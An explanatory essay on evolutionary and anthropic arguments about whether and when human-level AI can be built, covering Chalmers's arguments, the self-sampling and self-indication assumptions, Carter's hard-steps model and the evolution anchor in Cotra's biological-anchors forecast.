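Physicalism alone doesn't imply that we can build a thinking machine, since there might be something special about living tissue. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system rather than by what it is made of. Masley argues that physicalism makes functionalism likely. Suppose one of your neurons is replaced with a silicon chip that receives and sends the same signals at the same times. If only physical causes affect what you do, your behavior won't change. Your experience probably won't either, because you would report a sudden gap in your vision, and that report would be a change in behavior. The replacement can then be repeated, one neuron at a time, until most of the brain is silicon.

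The argument makes it hard to believe that intelligence depends on carbon, but it assumes that someone can make the chips. Masley accepts that silicon might be unable to do everything a neuron does, and that imitating the whole brain could take thousands of years or happen tomorrow. Only the first half of the argument matters for AGI, because AGI is defined by what a program can do, not by what it experiences.

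The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the brain to argue for human-level AI more directly:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
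4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" here means within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Critics have attacked each premise, including the claim that the brain is purely a machine. According to a strong form of Cartesian dualism, nonphysical processes influence the brain and may be impossible to emulate. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version, though he grants that the question isn't entirely settled. A physicalist has already ruled out such processes, so the objection applies to their starting assumption rather than to anything they later infer from the existence of humans.

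Others deny that a computer could do what the brain does. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain doesn't follow symbolic rules. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but adds that even if they succeed, an artificial system doesn't have to be a conventional computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could build something that uses them too.

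That reply works better for AI in Chalmers's broad sense than for AGI, which by definition consists of computer programs. If Penrose is right, people may be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human without being able to build AGI. Dreyfus's objection gives less reason to doubt that AGI is possible, because ordinary computers can run programs, such as neural networks, that don't work by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. A forecaster today can also check claims about the limits of computers against what AI systems do, but the imagined reasoner hasn't seen any AI systems.

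The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept that an emulation might behave exactly like a person but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence by behavior alone, because a system that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The definition of AGI is also based only on behavior.

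### The evolutionary argument

While the emulation argument starts from what the brain is, a second argument starts from how it came about. Moravec reasons that if something were too difficult for our technology ever to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either, so designing something as good as what evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compares this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Within a few decades of the first human flights, engineers had far surpassed the animals. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec takes the existence of several intelligent species as grounds for "great confidence" that people will match them "in short order".

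Chalmers sets out the argument in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The argument for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster.

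An opponent could reply that evolution needed help from a superintelligent being, a nonmechanical process, a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, counting extraordinary luck as a miracle. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first less plausible. We know that evolution produced human intelligence, but if Carter's argument about life also applies to intelligence, we can't infer from this whether it took extraordinary luck.

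Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate the steps that Chalmers's second premise combines. The first is that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so isn't hard for evolution. The second is that if it isn't hard for evolution, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers. The third is that if it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. (In another version, engineers rerun evolution on computers, which requires an estimate of the computation involved.)

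Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the third step, but they point out that the second needs support from outside the argument, such as evidence that people in general, or AI researchers in particular, are good at finding clever solutions. If that evidence were strong enough, it would make evolution irrelevant, because we would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution to solve. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers are about as capable as evolution at this kind of problem, or moderately more capable.

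The history of flight offers some of that outside support. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imaginary doubter who suspects that people will have to develop flying machines as evolution did, by adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The doubter also thinks it presumptuous to forecast flight from the date when engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The essay's data on engines vindicate the forecast. But flight is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

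Flight also shows how little an existence proof tells us about dates. People had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. The engine made airplanes possible, and Moravec likewise calls flight without enough power for its weight "heartbreakingly difficult".

Moravec thought that what AI lacked was computing power. By two different estimates, the computers of 1976 were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), replied that there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if programmed well enough. Neither doubted that human-level AI was possible, and both knew that evolution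 had produced brains. They disagreed about whether the main obstacle was hardware or ideas, which they couldn't determine from the existence of brains.

These forecasts all start from the fact that human intelligence evolved, but their dates differ because they come from beliefs about computers and programs. In the 1970s, Moravec believed that the hardware gap could close in ten years and hoped for machines equivalent to humans "perhaps by the next decade", which didn't happen. He later wrote, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, that the capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during our evolution. From trends like this, Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Chalmers, who considered software the bigger obstacle, wrote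 in 2010 that human-level AI would be a surprise before 2040 but was more likely than not before 2100.

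## Can we learn how hard intelligence is to produce from the fact that we exist?

The arguments of Moravec and Chalmers assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Our existence doesn't confirm this, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to consider the question. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in situations that contain observers.

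### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, counting only observers who actually exist. A reference class here is a set of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give hypotheses more weight in proportion to how many observers like you they imply.

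Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, but you can't see the room's number. Under SSA, heads and tails are still equally likely, because you would find yourself in a room either way. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it implies 100 times as many people in your position.

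You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, compared with only 1% of people if it landed tails, so the Bayes factor is 100 in favor of heads. Under SSA, the probability of heads rises from 50% to about 99%. Under SIA, the new factor cancels the earlier one, so the probability of heads is 50%.

Both rules treat the room number as evidence in the same way, but they differ over what you should believe before you see it. The blog post *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes followers of SSA as starting from a physical prior that ignores observers, then updating on where they find themselves. Followers of SIA also adjust that prior for the number of observers.

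### How much the choice matters for intelligence

Suppose the chance of a planet producing a civilization is either 1 in 100 (easy) or 1 in 10²⁰ (hard). We also assume that all civilizations have the same number of people, so we can count civilizations instead of observers.

| | 10²² planets | 10¹⁰ planets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilizations if easy | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ |
| Expected civilizations if hard | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
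| Bayes factor for easy under SSA | about 1 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Bayes factor for easy under SIA | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |

With 10²² planets, there will almost certainly be a civilization somewhere even if intelligence is hard to produce, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) our existence is almost no evidence about how hard it is. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favors the hypothesis that intelligence is easy by a factor of 10¹⁸, because there would be 10²⁰ civilizations if it is easy and only 100 if it is hard. With 10¹⁰ planets, there is only a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance that any civilization exists if intelligence is hard, so SSA also strongly favors the easy hypothesis.

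Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the general result from a close relative of SSA. If each of *N* planets has a chance *p* of producing observers, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

This probability is close to 1 when *p* is well above 1/*N* and falls toward zero below it. Our existence is therefore evidence only against values of *p* below about 1/*N*. A chance of 1 in 10²⁰ is well above that limit if there are 10²² planets and far below it if there are 10¹⁰.

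Brewer and colleagues add that SSA on its own presupposes that the observer exists, so a prior used with it should already reflect that fact. A forecaster can therefore include the factor of 10¹⁰ from the last column in either the prior or the evidence, but including it in both would count it twice.

We don't know how many planets there are, because we can't see beyond the observable universe. Suppose you think that 10¹⁰ and 10²² planets are equally likely, and that intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to produce, whatever the number of planets. Under SSA, your existence practically rules out hard intelligence with few planets and leaves the other three combinations equally likely. The probability that intelligence is easy to produce rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a Bayes factor of only 2. The probability that there are many planets also rises to 2/3. Under SIA, nearly all the probability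 goes to easy intelligence with many planets.

So our existence can be evidence for a larger world as well as for intelligence being easier to produce. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, uses this reasoning to support the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which many histories of the universe are real. If life is very unlikely in any one history, its existence is less surprising when there are many. Baxter says the argument works only if life is rare and its existence is legitimate evidence rather than something to assume from the start.

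### Objections to the self-sampling assumption

Under SSA, the answer can depend on the reference class, and SSA doesn't specify which class to use. In the coin story, you could put yourself in a class containing only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms. Shulman and Bostrom note that SSA would then leave the probability of heads at 50%.

The same choice affects what we can infer about intelligence. The table above includes only members of civilizations in the reference class. Suppose the class also includes animals, and that planets with animals are equally common whether intelligence is easy or hard. Members of civilizations then make up a smaller share of the class if intelligence is hard, so it is more surprising to find yourself among them. As long as animals greatly outnumber people, that share is about 10¹⁸ times larger if intelligence is easy, and SSA gives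 roughly the same answer as SIA.

Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice of reference class makes no difference to substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about countries' populations. Her birthplace is evidence about Wales's share of the combined population of Wales and the United States if those are the people in her class, or about its share of a larger total if she expands the class to the United Kingdom and North America. The two formulas differ because they describe different shares, but the results are consistent.

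This works for Alice, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem for intelligence. If the reference class includes animals, being a person is evidence about what share of the class are people, and that share depends on how hard intelligence is to evolve. You could exclude animals because they can't ask the question, but SSA doesn't require this.

Another objection is that SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which uses the number of people born so far to predict when humanity will end. Brewer and colleagues use a figure of about 50 billion for the number of people born before those alive today. Suppose you think it equally likely that 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live. Under SSA, your chance of having any particular place in the order of births is 1 in 100 billion in the first case and 1 in 100 trillion in the second. Your actual place therefore favors the smaller total by a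 factor of 1,000, and the probability of the larger total falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Under SIA, the larger total starts with a thousandfold advantage, which cancels this effect.

Many people doubt that we can learn so much about extinction just from our birth order. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference and argue that odd conclusions in unusual cases don't refute a statistical method. Someone from Monaco who knew nothing about other countries could reasonably give a 75% probability that Monaco has more people than the United States. The method misleads that person, but it misleads few people this way because very few come from Monaco.

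The post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* objects that SSA can also override ordinary evidence about the past. If archaeologists found overwhelming evidence that Neanderthals had vastly outnumbered modern humans, a follower of SSA who counted Neanderthals as observers would have reason to reject it, because a random observer would then probably have been a Neanderthal.

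### Objections to the self-indication assumption

The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already favors the more populated theory by a trillion to one.

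SIA has the same effect on the question of intelligence. If "hard" means that intelligence has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving, SIA favors "easy" over "hard" by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favored "hard" by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

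Supporters of SIA reply that other views have equally strange consequences. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian* argues that SIA follows from applying Bayes' rule to your own existence, and that strong independent arguments lead to many of its counterintuitive results. The doomsday case lends this some support, since the doomsday argument returns if you drop the adjustment for the number of observers. But serious problems with the alternatives don't show that the philosopher is right to cancel the experiment.

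A further difficulty, which Shulman and Bostrom note, is that if you give any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. The number of civilizations is then infinite whether intelligence is easy or hard, so the ratio of 10¹⁸ is no longer defined. You could restore it by counting civilizations per unit of space, but this requires a rule for weighting observers in infinite worlds, which SIA doesn't include. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that a follower of SIA would struggle to reject even the theory that each planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes".

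### What the absence of visible aliens changes

SIA applies to observers with the same evidence as ours, which includes living on an old planet and seeing no sign of anyone else. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few civilizations would appear as late in their planet's history as ours did. And if civilizations were common and tended to spread, one of them might have settled Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the tension between SIA, which leads us to expect a crowded universe, and the searches so far, which have found nobody but have covered only a small part of the possibilities. Followers of SIA therefore need to explain what keeps other civilizations out of sight.

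According to Shulman and Bostrom, this mostly changes what SIA implies about the fate of civilizations rather than how easily they arise. Civilizations may be common but unable to cross between stars, or they may destroy themselves first. Suppose you initially give such explanations only a 0.1% probability. In the example with 10²² planets, easy intelligence without expansion produces 10²⁰ civilizations that see an empty sky. Weighted by the 0.1% probability, they still count as 10¹⁷, compared with about 100 if intelligence is hard. The Bayes factor in favor of easy intelligence falls from 10¹⁸ to about 10¹⁵.

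This reasoning may also affect forecasts of very powerful AI. Shulman and Bostrom report Katja Grace's argument that advanced AI would be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA favors a universe full of civilizations that never spread, then SIA should lower our confidence that such AI is possible.

They think another application of SIA may make this point irrelevant. If computer simulations of people can be conscious, an advanced civilization could create far more observers with our experiences than would ever evolve naturally. SIA then favors the hypothesis that we are simulated, in which case the empty sky we see might not match the underlying world. That hypothesis also supports the view that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make such simulations easier to run. It allows intelligence to be somewhat harder to evolve, as long as civilizations are common enough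 to claim most of the resources that could support observers.

### Intelligence in other animals

A forecaster who rejects SIA needs other evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under SSA with a reference class of intelligent beings, the selection effect hides how hard a development was only if our existence required it. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth favors the 100% hypothesis by a factor of 100, because humans would exist whether or not bats had evolved it.

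The same reasoning applies to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, but a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognize themselves in mirrors.

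Since none of these animals is our ancestor, our existence didn't guarantee that they would become intelligent. They are evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to fairly complex learning without extraordinary luck. This rules out some of the ways in which human intelligence could have been hard to produce, and so makes it less likely that it was.

Human intelligence could still have been hard to evolve. An octopus brain may work in a way that can't develop into anything like human intelligence, just as a chess program can't easily become a general reasoner. All these animals also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. They may have inherited less visible features that helped intelligence evolve, too. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use related light-sensitive proteins and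 some of the same control genes.

The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence may be only weak evidence that the last stretch of its evolution was difficult, because humans may have prevented others from getting there. People drove many species to extinction and took over the role of dominant tool-user, so a civilization might usually be alone on its planet even if intelligence like its own evolves easily.

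### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolutionary events provides another kind of evidence. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. Carter, the physicist discussed earlier, thought it strange that the time intelligence took to evolve was so close to the total time Earth would stay habitable. Evolution and the aging of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take about the same time.

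Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on an average planet if the planet stayed habitable forever. If that time were much shorter than the actual habitable period, we should expect Earth to be younger than it is. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. If the time were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late in their habitable period, as Earth did. Carter concluded that the average time was probably much longer, and that civilizations are very rare.

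Carter attributed the long average time to hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each with a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ.

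On the few planets that complete every step within the habitable period *T*, the dates of the steps are distributed like *n* points placed at random along a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, and each gap has the same average length. The last gap is the time left after intelligence appears:

$$\text{expected remaining time} = \frac{T}{n+1}$$

With a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, one hard step would leave an average of 2.75 billion years, and four would leave 1.1 billion. In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened that period. Carter's 2007 update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised the estimate to five or six. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite other work that found a best fit of four steps but couldn't rule out as many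 as 12.

The model does limit how many hard steps, or lucky accidents, our history is likely to have included. If Earth has used 4.4 of its 5.5 billion habitable years, the probability that a successful planet with *n* hard steps would finish this early is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson, and about 1 in 5 billion for 100 steps. The model also suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

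But we can learn almost nothing from the dates about how hard each step was. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, the last three took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Someone who heard only about successes couldn't tell which of those three was the 100-hour lock. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt.

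### What the dates say about rarity

Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed that the common inference that life starts easily depends mostly on the prior. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve after life begins, observers will exist only on planets where life began early. They would therefore see an early start even if the chance of life beginning were arbitrarily low.

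Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended this approach to four transitions. In one version of their model, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and language and intelligence about now. The prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the expected waiting time for each transition, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁰ billion years.

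Updating on the dates greatly reduces the probability of very short waiting times, but not of very long ones. Fast transitions would have happened sooner. As waiting times increase without limit, however, the likelihood of the observed dates levels off above zero, because the calculation includes only planets where every transition succeeded. When the model includes just the origins of life and intelligence, over 90% of the posterior probability falls on waiting times that give an Earth-like planet less than a 1% chance of completing both. With three transitions, the share is about 99%.

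The result depends on the longest waiting time the prior allows, since the dates fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a trillion trillion. Some of the reported numbers also seem wrong. In one version with two transitions, the paper gives a 32% probability that the chance of completing both is below 1 in 10²⁴. But even if both had the longest waiting time allowed, the chance of completing them in 5.2 billion years would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. The general finding that the dates can't exclude extreme rarity doesn't depend on these figures.

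Discovering a second, independent origin of life would make very long waiting times for that transition implausible. Biologists already have such evidence for multicellular life, which seems to have arisen more than 40 times. Adopting SIA would reverse the result, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, but they leave it out because of its other consequences.

The astronomer David Kipping reached a more hopeful conclusion about life, though not about intelligence. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, compared a very fast origin of life with a very slow one, while treating the speed at which intelligence evolves as unknown. The least favorable case for fast life is that intelligence evolves slowly. If the first evidence of life dates from a time *t* after Earth became habitable, and *t* is short enough, the Bayes factor for fast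 life is then

$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

Undisputed microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago are slightly too late for this formula, but a related one gives a factor of 2.8. Disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give a factor of 8.7. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. With *T* at 5.3 billion years and *t* at about 0.2 billion, the factor is 13. This result assumes that the new date is right and applies only to planets with conditions like Earth's, which may be rare.

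A factor of 13 would raise a 50% probability that life starts quickly to 93%, but would raise a 7% probability only to 50%. For intelligence, Kipping found odds of about 3 to 2 in favor of it being rare. Those odds compare a slow process with the whole range of possible speeds, because the four-billion-year wait already rules out a very fast one.

These studies also differ in which facts they treat as evidence. Brewer and colleagues show that two formulas from earlier work on the origin of life, which seemed to conflict, are parts of the same calculation. Let λ be the rate at which life starts, *N* the number of habitable planets, *t*ₐ the time life took to appear on Earth, and *t*ₙ the time from Earth's formation until now. The full likelihood is proportional to

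$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda T}\right) \times \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t_n}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}} \times \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda t_n}}$$

The three factors represent the existence of any observers, the present date, and the date when life began. One earlier study used only the last factor, which puts the other two facts in the prior. A simplified version of Kipping's approach uses the last two and puts only existence in the prior. Each choice is valid if the prior accounts for the facts the factors leave out. With many planets, the first factor makes little difference unless λ is extremely small, and life could still be very rare despite its early start.

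### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter's argument assumes that nothing else delayed our arrival. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that intelligence could not evolve until Earth had changed. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and modern humans. These seem to have happened once each, at fairly even intervals, as the hard-steps model predicts.

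Oxygen levels could explain much of why we appeared late in Earth's history. People can't live for long periods with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, and there was almost none until more than two billion years ago.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the five events were unique. Earlier lineages may have taken the same steps and died out without leaving a trace. For instance, something similar to the origin of light-gathering structures in plants and algae has happened at least twice, though biologists long considered it a one-time event. The ancestor of plants and algae acquired these structures by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and a group of amoebas did something similar within the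 last 140 million years. Only three species of these amoebas are known, and if such a small group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about it. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have blocked later ones. The first living things could have outcompeted any newcomers, and the oxygen that their descendants released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Proponents of the geological account present it as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model. Their account works only if the changes in Earth's environment were likely. If the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, intelligent life is still improbable, but for a geological reason instead of a biological one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This shifted probability toward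 faster transitions but didn't rule out extremely slow ones. They consider chance the simpler explanation, because a rival account must explain the long delay before each transition. But the geological account does offer such explanations, so the late arrival of humans is weaker evidence that intelligent life is rare than Carter thought.

For AI, it also matters which steps were hard. A fluke in the evolution of brains or language might make AGI harder to build, but a fluke in the origin of life or complex cells wouldn't, because engineers don't have to create either. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers one candidate of each kind, symbolic language and the genetic code. Shulman and Bostrom note that if most of the evolutionary innovations relevant to AI came after the first nervous systems, the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants remains significant, because it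 concerns that period. They conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence wasn't very hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. If the claim is false, producing AI by rerunning evolution on a computer may require simulating a vast number of planets to succeed once.

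## How has evolution been used to put a date on advanced AI?

Forecasters can estimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution on a computer, though this would be a wasteful way to build AI. If engineers can search for intelligent systems at least as efficiently as natural selection did, this estimate is a rough upper limit on the computation they need. The year when someone can afford that much computation is then a rough latest date for advanced AI.

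### The evolution anchor

The best-known forecast of this kind is a draft report from Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, known as anchors. The evolution anchor adds up the activity of every nervous system since neurons first appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lay out the steps:

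1. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. On average, about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time.
3. Each performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, which is around 10⁴ operations per second. (An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.)

Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations, nearly all of them performed by small animals. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, the eight billion people alive today perform about as much computation as all those worms, but the human population has been in the billions for only a tiny part of the billion years.

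The evolution anchor is the highest of the six:

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of about half a minute | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with tasks of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
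| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with tasks of about a year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. Anyone who gives it more will get later dates.

To turn operations into years, you need to know how much computation developers already use and how fast that is growing. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10²³ operations, a factor of 10¹⁸ below the evolution anchor. Cotra expected *effective* computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 32 years, but Cotra expected growth to slow before then because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Across all six anchors, the median date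 for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

### What counts as evolution's computation

Simulating evolution would also require simulating animals' bodies and the world they live in, as Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere both pointed out in reviews of the forecast. The computation this adds depends almost entirely on how detailed the world has to be. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, by Ahuja and Schmidt's estimate, and running a supercomputer's simulation of the atmosphere for that long would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. But a blogger called Meandering Moose argued that an upper bound requires simulating molecules, and got 10⁶⁰ operations even when assuming one operation per atom per second, a rate that is probably far too low.

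Nobody knows which of these worlds would be detailed enough to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed one that might, then gave up. They also noticed that critics were confusing the computation evolution performed with the computation people would need to imitate it. Only the second is relevant to an upper limit on the computation AI would need, and it is much harder to estimate.

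Another approach, by the forecaster Ege Erdil, treats Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. It uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At a temperature close to that of space, Earth's energy budget would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil cut this by about 11 orders of magnitude because Earth is warmer than space, real physical systems are far less efficient than the limit, one operation takes hundreds of erasures, and most sunlight does nothing for evolution. That leaves about 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

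When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain, they got 6 × 10⁴⁰. Using the efficiency of the whole human body, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both results are close to Cotra's figure, which is reassuring because the methods are so different, but they agree only on how much computation animals did. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy budget doesn't limit what a rerun of evolution would require.

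The 10⁴¹ figure may also be too high, because natural selection is a slow and inefficient way to search. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight to 3% for this reason.

### Correcting for luck

These figures are for a single planet, but rerunning evolution might take many planets if Earth was lucky. If only one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, the upper bound rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁶¹ operations. Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and worried that it could make the estimate worthless.

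In the discussion that followed, Erdil found a reason why the correction might be much smaller. Suppose intelligence requires *N* hard steps in sequence. As in Carter's model, the chance that a planet completes them all in time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ᴺ. Simulating twice as many planets only doubles the chance that one of them succeeds. Running one planet for twice as long multiplies its chance by 2ᴺ, because the extra time helps with every step. If the chance starts at 1 in 10²⁰, it gets close to 1 when the planet runs *k* times as long, where

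$$k^N \times 10^{-20} \approx 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \approx 10^{20/N}$$

The correction is therefore about 20/*N* orders of magnitude:

| Hard steps | Extra computation | New ceiling (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ times | 10⁶¹ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁵¹ |
| 6 | about 2,000 times | about 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 100 times | 10⁴³ |

Hanson, whose work on hard steps also supplied the 1-in-10²⁰ figure, estimates that there were about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than about six orders of magnitude and could be zero. Hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, probably none of them was a hard step.

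I would not lean heavily on the small numbers in this table.

 They depend on Hanson's 1 in 10²⁰, which comes from a model of how far apart expanding civilizations are. If the universe is much bigger than the part we can see, the true chance could be far lower, and Erdil accepts that no limit on the correction would then follow. (Someone who uses the self-indication assumption has less to worry about, because it strongly favors intelligence being easy to evolve.)

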